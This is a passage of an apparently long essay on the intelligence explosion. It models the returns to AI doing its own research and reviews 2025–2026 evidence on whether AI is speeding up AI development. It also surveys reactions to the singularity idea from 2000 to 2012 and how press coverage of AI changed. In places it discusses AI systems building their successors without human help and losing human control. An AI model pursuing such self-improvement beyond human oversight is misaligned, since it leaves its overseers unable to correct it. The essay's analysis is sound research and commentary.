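| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
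| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 512 years | 1,023 years |

With r = 2, infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months. With r = 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. With r = 0.5, progress never stops, but it soon becomes too slow to notice. An explosion therefore requires r to be greater than 1. The speed explosion that Yudkowsky described in 1996, in which every doubling takes half as long as the last, corresponds to an extremely large r.

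The table also shows that raising r above 1 need not speed up progress dramatically. With r = 1.2, the model still reaches infinity, after about nine years. But a thousandfold improvement takes 6.3 years instead of the 10 it takes at r = 1, which is fast but not the overnight change that Vinge imagined.

The same arithmetic applies to computer chips. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Performance therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5. Bloom and colleagues were right that ideas got much harder to find, and Yudkowsky was right that progress would have become faster and faster if engineers had sped up with their chips. Thorstad's evidence from chips doesn't rule out an explosion, because it shows that r was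 finite, not that it was less than 1.

This doesn't mean that chips were about to set off an intelligence explosion, since transistors can't do the engineers' work. The result also depends on measuring performance by the number of transistors. If doubling that number makes a chip only slightly more useful to a chip designer, the return that matters is lower.

### Computing power and experiments

The model assumes that research needs only thinking, but AI researchers also run experiments, which take computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of models it released.

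Suppose a project takes six months of thinking and six months of experiments. If AI systems do the thinking a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over six months, so research goes only about twice as fast. A larger speedup depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. A brilliant researcher might need fewer of them, or learn as much from smaller ones. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this by studying how companies responded when the relative cost of researchers and computing changed, but their results were inconclusive.

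Training also causes delay. Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that training a new system from scratch takes months. If it always took three months, each doubling would take at least that long, just as a fixed delay in making chips would have prevented Yudkowsky's finite date. They think both problems may be avoidable. For example, developers can use a more efficient algorithm to finish training sooner instead of training a larger model, or can improve an existing model without starting again.

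A third possibility is that better algorithms only help people who have enough chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training computing, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms help until their quality reaches T, after which any further improvement requires more data centres. There is some evidence for a milder version, as one study they cite found that progress in algorithms was worth a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones.

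Some of the gains may also be one-off. A program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast, however intelligent the engineer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the work that suit it, and progress then slows until the other parts catch up.

On the other side, the model leaves out money. More capable AI earns more revenue, which companies spend on more chips, data and researchers. Even if software alone has a return below 1, this larger loop might be strong enough to keep progress accelerating. It would be slower than a software-only loop, because factories and power stations take time to build.

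### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson concluded from the record of AI algorithms that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In a forum comment, Davidson showed how he reached his own figure:

- He started at 1.4, an estimate for programs that recognize images.
- He doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes the resulting AI more capable.
- He raised it to 4 to include improvements that developers make after the main training.
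- He lowered it to 3, because in an explosion driven only by software, the computing power available for experiments would stop growing.
- He lowered it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer find easy improvements by moving to larger computers.
- He lowered it to 1.2, because returns probably fall as software gets closer to its limits.

His range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes almost three years at the low end and about seven months at the high end. He spread his probability evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, which gives about a 58% chance that r is above 1.

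The steps are sensible, but almost all of them are judgements. Only the first starts from a direct measurement, and it concerns image recognition. If he had multiplied the figure by slightly less than two, or reduced it slightly more, his central estimate would have fallen below 1. His calculation is a good reason to take an explosion seriously, but it gives little support for expecting one.

Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler method in September 2026. They started from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so reaching a given level of capability takes a third as much computing as it did a year before. They assumed research effort also tripled every year, since the number of researchers and the supply of chips were growing at about that rate. If both grow equally fast, r = 1.

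That alone would put AI exactly on the line only if AI did all the research in proportion to its performance, which it doesn't. So they also asked how much more research gets done when AI improves. They measured improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

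Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, those 4.5 points have to double the amount of research, so each point must add about 15%. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, and its models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, so 4.5 points increase research by slightly less than half. The economists concluded that the loops were "not currently strong enough", although they were getting stronger.

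That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The fourfold figure comes from the staff's own estimates and is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker. But the 9% is an average over 16 points. If all of the benefit came from the last eight, each of those points added about 19%, so the threshold has already been passed.

The value of r matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, covering every kind of improvement to AI software, that has efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and each point would need to add only about 7%, so even 9% would be enough. But if research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold, r is lower than they assumed. Their result is best treated as a method that needs better data, and they say much the same. In a July note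 for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

### Is AI research already speeding up?

AI companies are using AI for much more of their research than a year ago. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. At this level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

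The index measures who does the work but not how fast it gets done. If Claude's 26% took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people have to check what Claude produces. The news site The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

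Other figures also measure activity more than progress. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Companies probably wouldn't spend this much on something useless, but the spending doesn't show what they got for it.

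Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from the code figures that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. This could follow from a standard economic model in which research output is the geometric mean of code and other work. In that model, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. But he assumed that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. AI systems write code so easily that people now have little reason to keep it short or to leave out features that hardly matter. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

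Asking researchers directly is not much better, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In a 2025 METR experiment, however, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better judges of their effect.

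In February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the risks from automated research were low. METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support this argument. The survey was small and its questions were too coarse. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated.

It would be more convincing if AI systems made discoveries that people would otherwise have had to make. METR tested this using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup had taken about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an advanced version of the program. According to The Decoder, AI agents had so far made only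 small contributions.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026) offer an explanation in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. It quickly picks everything within reach and is then no use until someone builds a taller robot. An agent that finds twenty improvements in its first week may find none in its second, so its early results are weak evidence of how long it can keep finding them.

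If feedback were already strong, models should be improving faster than before. Anthropic examined its own models' scores on the Epoch index and found that they rose 1.86 times as fast after Claude Opus 4.5 as before it, or 4.28 times as fast when the change was measured from Opus 4.6 instead. The second figure depends on only two months of data, from February to April 2026, and on one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. A single jump could come from a larger training run, without AI having contributed to the research. The faster pace would be evidence of a feedback loop only if it lasted through several more models and exceeded what companies' growing spending can explain.

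Forecasters disagree about what will happen next. In a METR study in August 2025, the typical expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records put the chance at 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help.

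Those two events are different, because an AI might build its successor no faster than people would. Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate the speed in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They estimated that if a software-driven explosion happens, there is about a 60% chance that it would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into one.

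## How was the idea received between 2000 and 2012?

The best-known early response to Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* came from Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who found its forecasts believable and frightening. Joy met Kurzweil in 1998 and read part of the book before it came out. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, he wrote that he had once expected Moore's law to last only until about 2010. Recent progress in molecular electronics had led him to think that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would be enough for the machines Kurzweil and Moravec described.

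Self-replication frightened Joy most. A robot, engineered microbe or nanomachine that copies itself can keep spreading, while a bomb explodes only once. He also thought a small group might be able to use the new technologies with little more than knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

Kurzweil replied that only a totalitarian government could enforce such a broad ban, and that the ban would drive research underground. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and his co-author Paul Duguid objected that Joy had left society out of his forecast. Genetically modified food had also looked unstoppable until public opposition slowed it. This is a good reason to doubt that technology develops regardless of what people do, but it doesn't show that the machines Joy predicted are impossible.

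Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had helped to popularize virtual reality, doubted that superintelligent machines were coming soon. In "One Half of a Manifesto" (2000), he called the outlook of Kurzweil and others "cybernetic totalism", the belief that everything, including a person, is best understood as a pattern of information, and that faster computers will bring better minds. Lanier agreed that hardware was improving exponentially, but he thought large programs were as unreliable as ever.

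Lanier also thought the belief could do harm even if the machines never arrived, because people would lower their own standards to make computers look intelligent. If a computer passes the Turing test, he pointed out, nobody can tell from the result whether the computer has become more like a person or the judge has become more like a computer.

### Reviews of Kurzweil's 2005 book

Reviewers of *The Singularity Is Near* were mostly sceptical, but few thought it worthless. In *Nature*, the physicist Paul Davies called the speculation great fun and told readers to take it with a huge dose of salt. Janet Maslin of the *New York Times* admired the book's ambition but found much of it "pie in the sky". Bill Gates, in an endorsement printed with the book, called Kurzweil the best person he knew at predicting the future of AI.

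Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, disagreed with Kurzweil mainly about the odds and the date. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a 2008 blog post, he accepted that people might have superintelligent AI and uploaded minds in a hundred years. But he thought this was less likely than people commonly supposed, and that it didn't excuse neglecting war, poverty or climate change. He introduced his view as one that "many in the nerd community" would find strange and paradoxical. The joke works only if many of his readers leaned towards Kurzweil, which suggests that in some circles doubters, rather than believers, already had to explain themselves.

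### The IEEE Spectrum issue

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity. Its editor Glenn Zorpette complained in *Waiting for the Rapture* of "a drumbeat of respectful and essentially credulous articles in the science press". He thought editors who would have been embarrassed to run a story about UFOs ran these articles because some believers in the singularity had impressive achievements, though usually in other fields.

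Zorpette began his case against Kurzweil's hope of living indefinitely by asserting, without argument, that "we all know it's wrong". He also pointed to careless extrapolation and to dates that conveniently fell within the believers' own lifetimes. But he accepted that the brain is a computer and thought someone would eventually build a conscious machine.

The magazine also asked ten well-known scientists, engineers and investors for their opinions. The table summarizes their answers as they appear in Andy Ross's abridgement of the issue.

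| Respondent | Answer |
|---|---|
| Steven Pinker, psychologist at Harvard | There is "not the slightest reason" to believe in it. Being able to imagine a future doesn't make it likely, and processing power doesn't magically solve problems. |
| Gordon Moore, co-founder of Intel, after whom Moore's law is named | Unlikely, "at least for a long time". Human ability involves more than intellect, such as skill with the hands. |
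| Jeff Hawkins, founder of Palm | There will never be runaway growth in intelligence, though people will build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly. |
| T. J. Rodgers, founder of Cypress Semiconductor | He doesn't believe in it. As with extraterrestrial life, we would have seen it by now. |
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | It might happen someday, but probably not in the next couple of centuries. |
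| Gordon Bell, computer designer at Microsoft Research | He basically supports the idea, but has trouble seeing the specific steps that would lead there. |
| John Casti, who builds computer simulations of social systems | It is scientifically and philosophically sound. The only real issue is how long it will take. |
| Jim Fruchterman, head of the non-profit Benetech | It is plausible, in the sense of a major shift in the rate of technological change. |
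| Eric Hahn, former chief technology officer of Netscape | Machine intelligence is exciting, but better health and education for existing people would achieve more. |
| Esther Dyson, technology investor | The singularity that interests her will come from biology. |

Half of the ten rejected the idea or put it far in the future. A blogger who writes about biology in science fiction noted that only Casti, Hahn and Fruchterman expected a singularity within 70 years. But the ten interpreted the question differently. Hawkins said runaway growth would "never" happen but still expected machines to surpass people, which most readers would count as a large part of a singularity. Fruchterman expected a singularity but meant something much milder by it. Rodgers's comparison with extraterrestrial life is odd for an event that is supposed to lie in the future, unless he meant that other civilizations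 would already have had theirs.

A directory of leading thinkers in the same issue labelled Bostrom a "true believer" who expected a singularity within 30 years. He complained, pointing out that the magazine had also correctly quoted him as giving superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

The most dismissive criticism came from brain science. The journalist John Horgan quoted the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who called claims about imminent uploading of minds "pretty much crap", and Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". They had strong evidence for their main point, because nobody knew how the brain produces consciousness or stores memories. But an intelligence explosion requires neither conscious machines nor uploaded people. Zorpette had put conscious machines at the centre of every version of the singularity, so much of the report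 attacked Kurzweil's hope of immortality and did not address Good's argument.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks was more sympathetic. He expected AGI, though probably not before 2030, and thought the singularity would be "a period, not an event", during which people would gradually take on machine parts. He proposed judging progress by whether a machine could recognize objects as well as a two-year-old, use language as well as a four-year-old, handle things as well as a six-year-old and understand other people as well as an eight-year-old. He said this might take 10 years or 100.

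### Nordmann's grandmother

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) made the most original attack in the issue by denying that progress was speeding up at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power and antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen mainly computers and the contraceptive pill, as well as Moon landings "with little to come of it".

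Readers posted long lists of what Nordmann had left out, from heart pacemakers to container shipping. Neither his list nor theirs settles much, because progress has no agreed unit. The mortality figure is better evidence against Kurzweil's claim that the overall pace of progress doubles every decade, but it has little bearing on Good's argument. One reader complained that Nordmann had hardly discussed whether anyone could build an AI that improves itself.

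Nordmann also mocked forecasters who extend a trend without asking what produced it. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40 bits, or five letters. On this basis, he reported, enthusiasts expected such interfaces to be as fast as speech by 2020. That date doesn't follow from the figures. Twentyfold growth every four years would have matched speech, at about 150 words a minute, by around 2013, while adding the same number of bits each year would have reached only about four words a minute in 2020.

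In 2023 two research teams reported implants that turned paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute. The technology Nordmann had ridiculed was by then about halfway to its target, though he was right that nobody could predict the date from the curve.

He suggested a reason why so many experts went along with the idea. Scientists judge extraordinary claims harshly in their own field, but on a large project that mixes, say, electronics with physiology, they have to take claims from other fields on trust, and they all want the project to succeed. That could explain why funding proposals promise too much. It seems to explain less about Vinge or Kurzweil, who worked out their forecasts without any such project.

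### The AI researchers' panel

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI listed 25 members and said the panel would examine subjects including Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity. Nineteen members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

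In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". The panellists also doubted a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

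This is the best evidence of what leading AI researchers thought at the time, but it is a summary with no vote and no probabilities. It also doesn't explain why the panellists thought an explosion unlikely. The closest it comes is a remark that AI scientists themselves found the field's progress somewhat disappointing, given earlier hopes. The chairs described an intelligence explosion as computers designing computers "more intelligent than themselves", without specifying whether the gains would continue. Some panellists wanted researchers to define the term better and study how likely the different versions were.

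The panel also wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Its members evidently took the question seriously enough to work on it, but thought the public worried too much. The *New York Times* reported the meeting under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which is nearly the opposite of what Horvitz and Selman wrote.

### "The rapture of the nerds"

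Horvitz told the *Times* that technologists were offering "almost religious visions" that resembled the Rapture, when, in some Protestant teaching, Christ takes believers up to heaven. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) had already called the singularity "the Rapture for nerds".

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, turned the joke into an argument. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compared the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient apocalyptic writings such as the Book of Revelation and 1 Enoch. He found the same story in both:

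| | Ancient apocalyptic writings | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | The body limits the mind and then dies |
| What will end it soon | God | Evolution, through technology |
| What comes next | A new kingdom free of evil | A virtual world of intelligent machines |
| What people will become | Angelic beings with glorified bodies | Uploaded minds that live as software |
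| What happens to the dead | God resurrects them | Computers simulate them |
| Why it must happen | God has planned it | Progress is inevitable |

Geraci could also cite Kurzweil, who had written of a "spiritual quest" and of the need for a new religion. He also drew a comparison with Japan. In Shinto, spiritual power can be present in rocks, trees and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. A robot could therefore be sacred as a physical object, without anyone having to leave the body. Geraci concluded that a society's religion shapes what its people hope for from machines.

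The parallels with Moravec and Kurzweil are close, and they are unlikely to all be coincidence. But Geraci wrote that the beliefs are "the result of" Judaeo-Christian ones, and Japan is weak evidence for that because it differs from America in many ways besides religion. The comparison is also mostly about how people welcomed robots, not whether they expected an intelligence explosion. People everywhere fear death, and they might hope to escape it through technology without being influenced by the Book of Revelation.

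His pattern fits other writers less well. Good's argument doesn't include uploading or resurrection, and he was unsure whether the result would be good or bad. Vinge thought extinction was possible. The novelist Charles Stross, whom Geraci also discusses, described selfish machines that use uploaded human minds as money.

The philosopher John Gray traced a longer history and was more hostile. In *Black Mass* (2007) he argued that modern political utopias carry on the Christian hope of a final salvation. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) he placed Kurzweil after two earlier groups who wanted science to defeat death: the Victorian researchers who looked for evidence of ghosts, and the Bolsheviks who hoped technology would one day raise the dead. Geraci mostly wanted the religious content to be acknowledged openly, but Gray thought the whole project was a mistake because people who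 try to escape death through science are treating it as magic.

The idea's resemblance to apocalyptic belief doesn't show that a singularity won't happen. Fear of nuclear war fits the same pattern, and the weapons are real. An astronomer who warns that an asteroid will destroy a city also sounds like a prophet, but others can test her warning by checking the orbit. Kurzweil answered that his expectations came from studying technological trends, not from faith. That is a fair reply as long as the trends support what he expects, but they are much stronger evidence for faster computers than for bringing back the dead.

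The comparison is more useful for explaining who believes, and how firmly. It helps explain why Kurzweil combined forecasts of intelligent machines, uploaded minds and endless life, though any one could come true without the others. It may also explain why some believers are more certain than the evidence justifies. In *In the Year 9595*, published in Scientific American, *Skeptic* magazine editor Michael Shermer said he grew suspicious whenever prophets expected the biggest event in history within their own lifetimes, and that he wanted to hear someone predict it for the year 7510 instead.

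Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 study of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI did not support Shermer's suspicion. It found no sign that forecasters placed human-level AI just before their own expected deaths. More than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years ahead. This suggests a common bias other than fear of death, since a date in that range is near enough to be exciting but too distant for anyone to check soon.

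### The organizations behind the idea

By then believers had built organizations. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013) in 2000. He first intended to build a self-improving AI as soon as possible. Within a few years he decided that one would probably be dangerous unless its builders first learned to give it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem.

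The institute was better known for its conferences. It held seven Singularity Summits between 2006 and 2012, the first at Stanford University and the rest in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. In *Machine Intelligence*, a report for *Forbes*, Myers (2009) put attendance at the 2009 Summit in New York at more than 800, with weekend tickets at $498. The speakers that year included Kurzweil, Chalmers and Stephen Wolfram, the founder of the search engine Wolfram Alpha.

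The organizers also invited sceptics. Hofstadter spoke immediately after Kurzweil in 2006, and *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blogger's account of the day, found the two talks equally interesting. Hofstadter doubted that a singularity would come soon and didn't want one. In a 2008 interview quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008), he said he preferred a world in which computers are "still very very stupid". Pinker, who had told *IEEE Spectrum* there was no reason to believe in a singularity, spoke at the 2012 Summit. The speaker lists are therefore poor evidence of who believed in a singularity, but they do show that well-known scientists no longer minded speaking at an event named after it.

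Technology companies sent senior people. At the 2007 Summit, Brooks asked Google's Peter Norvig whether the company had noticed any unexpected behaviour emerging in its network, and Norvig said no. In October 2008 Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, gave a talk called "Countdown to Singularity", four months after Intel's co-founder Moore had described himself as a sceptic. An audience member wrote in *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008) that he was convinced nobody would be able to dismiss the idea as irrelevant any longer, though whether the singularity would happen was a different question.

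The Summits also helped the AI company DeepMind get started. Its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit and used the occasion to meet Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and one of the institute's main donors. Thiel became an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014.

Singularity University had more money and much less to do with the singularity. Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize Foundation, announced it in 2009, with support from Google and a campus at a NASA research centre in California. It was not an accredited university. Its first summer course took 40 students, at $25,000 each, and taught them to apply fast-improving technologies to problems such as poverty and disease. It also ran shorter courses for executives. Geraci saw its creation as proof of how credible the apocalyptic vision had become, but it is better evidence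 that the name attracted customers, since a manager could take a course on robotics and cheap sensors without expecting machines to outthink people. In late 2012 the university took over the Summits from the institute.

### How far was it dismissed?

Pinker, Rodgers and several of the neuroscientists more or less dismissed the idea. The AI researchers on the AAAI panel thought an intelligence explosion unlikely but still asked for research on it. Most other academics paid the idea little attention. Chalmers remarked in 2010 that one might expect philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers to take a great interest in the singularity, but that they had not. His own paper helped to change this. In 2012 the academic publisher Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays for and against the idea, which reprinted Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel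 Chairs*.

Some critics objected to how people talked about the singularity more than to the forecast itself. According to a reader's summary in *The Superlative Summary* (2007), the rhetoric scholar Dale Carrico allowed that medicine might one day stop ageing but thought it counterproductive to discuss this as a goal. Nordmann likewise thought the idea of a singularity distracted people from problems technology was already causing. Someone could hold these objections and still think a singularity fairly likely, so these critics don't belong among the people who thought it impossible.

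Journalists were usually interested in the idea, though they often doubted it. Geraci called Kurzweil "a media sensation" and listed a *Rolling Stone* profile, a favourable article in the *New York Times* and a documentary, *Transcendent Man*, that sold out at the 2009 Tribeca Film Festival. The *Rolling Stone* writer didn't share Kurzweil's views and quoted several opponents, but gave him space to explain them. Dvorsky (2010), a sympathizer, however, wrote in *There's More to Singularity Studies Than Kurzweil* that the public had become less enthusiastic about Kurzweil since *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, perhaps out of impatience with his timelines. Geraci and Dvorsky published in the same year, and neither had measured public opinion.

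The technology industry was the most divided. Moore, Hawkins and Rodgers, who had all built successful hardware companies, rejected the idea, while Thiel backed it with money and Google supported Kurzweil's university. In December 2012 Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering to work on machine learning and language. His forecasts had evidently not deterred the company, though it could have wanted him for this work without accepting his prediction of a singularity in 2045.

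## How visible did the idea become?

Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, later helped measure how the press covered AI. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) studied the more than three million articles that the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz kept every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left more than 8,000. Three paid workers read each paragraph and rated, on five-point scales, how closely it related to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked which hopes and worries it expressed, from a fixed list. Fast and Horvitz dropped the paragraphs rated low for relevance and counted the articles that the rest came from. They divided this count by the number of articles the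 newspaper published that year, so the result would not rise just because the newspaper had grown.

Coverage of AI fell after 1987, when enthusiasm for the field collapsed, reached its lowest level in 1995, and began to climb steeply in late 2009. According to HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study by its authors, the share of articles that discussed AI more than quadrupled between 2009 and 2016. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

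Worries about AI changed more than the general mood. The complaint that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988. By the 2010s it was less common, and the share of AI articles that mentioned people losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s.

That increase is based on only 231 mentions of loss of control over thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if just one of the three workers marked it. When they tested this rule on a different worry, military uses of AI, 81% of the marked paragraphs did express it. If the rule was equally accurate for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions were mistakes. Requiring two votes would have removed the mistakes in the military test, but also 41% of the genuine mentions.

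Even so, the trend is probably real. Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the rated paragraphs and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Worry about loss of control followed a similar path in those posts.

They concluded that more of the public believed researchers might soon be able to build dangerous AI. The count of worried articles doesn't support this very well, because it measures awareness rather than belief. One of their examples is the alarmed *Times* report on Horvitz's panel in 2009, which added to the count even though the panel was sceptical.

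Fast and Horvitz report even less about the singularity. They gave the workers two labels for it, one for a singularity that benefits people, for instance by making them immortal, and one for a singularity that replaces or kills them. They describe no trend in either. Their search would also have missed any paragraph about Kurzweil that didn't contain "AI", "robot" or "artificial intelligence".

The subject keywords that the *Times* attached to its articles are weak evidence of how visible the idea became. "Nanotechnology" and "longevity" were among the keywords most strongly associated with AI in 2000 to 2004, when Kurzweil and Joy were arguing about both, and "doomsday" was among them in 2010 to 2015. The association with "science fiction" had peaked in the early 1990s. For the years before 1986, Fast and Horvitz had only short abstracts. Forty of them mentioned AI, the first in 1977, twelve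 years after Good's paper came out.

### Other counts, and the trouble with the word

Studies of other newspapers agree that coverage of AI grew but differ on its tone. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) reviews several of them. Nguyen and Hekman found that AI was everywhere in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* by the mid-2010s, and that the coverage became more critical. Garvey and Maskal found that most AI news between 1956 and 2018 was positive. Both could be right, because coverage can grow more critical and still be mostly favourable.

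Critical coverage was often not about superintelligence. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) cites Nguyen's finding that 47% of articles centred on AI explicitly mentioned risks, but he studied data-related risks. A reader could therefore see hundreds of such articles without encountering Good's argument.

A few people also account for much of the press coverage of AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites a study of thirty years of British and American coverage in which the ten most cited AI scholars received 70% of the space given to AI scholars. In another sample, of 3,098 articles, one journalist, Cade Metz, had written more than 200. Coverage can rise sharply when a few well-known people start talking about superintelligence, even if no one else has changed their mind.

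Google's public tools chart how often people search for a word and how often it appears in books, but a chart of "singularity" would be hard to interpret because the word has several meanings. Mathematicians and physicists use it often, older books use it to mean oddness, and it is also the title of a 2010 video game. If 90% of uses had nothing to do with technology, a fivefold increase in the technological use would raise the total by only 40%, assuming the other uses stayed the same.

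"AGI" also stands for "adjusted gross income", so American searches for it should rise every spring, when people file their taxes. "Superintelligence" has fewer other meanings, but some of its uses after 2014 refer to a famous book with that title.

### From *Time*'s cover to ChatGPT

In February 2011, *Time* put the singularity on its cover with the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". The article, by Lev Grossman, was mostly about Kurzweil. It was probably many readers' first encounter with the idea, and the headline emphasized immortality, which Good's argument doesn't depend on.

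Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew attention to a different part of the idea by arguing that a superintelligent machine could be very hard to control and might destroy humanity in pursuit of a goal its builders had chosen badly. The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

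Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" in his argument because people had used it in so many senses and it had picked up utopian associations. The Singularity Institute had dropped the word from its name the year before. The idea of an intelligence explosion was reaching more people as some of its best-known advocates were abandoning the word, so counting uses of "singularity" in these years would miss much of the growth.

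In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and many AI researchers signed it. The letter made the subject more respectable. But it didn't mention a singularity, and a researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away could have signed it, so the signatures don't show how many of the signatories expected an intelligence explosion.

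ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, made AI more visible than any book or letter had, because anyone could try it. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* finds that media attention to AI rose tenfold from the six months before the release to the six months after. Coverage also linked AI more closely with danger.

Two more open letters came out during those months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute also asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually outsmart and replace them. In May, Altman, Hassabis and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Neither letter contained the word "singularity". The May statement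 is better evidence of what its signatories believed than the 2015 letter, because nobody would call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority if they thought extinction impossible. But it doesn't show that they expected a runaway process, since AI could also cause a disaster in other ways, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

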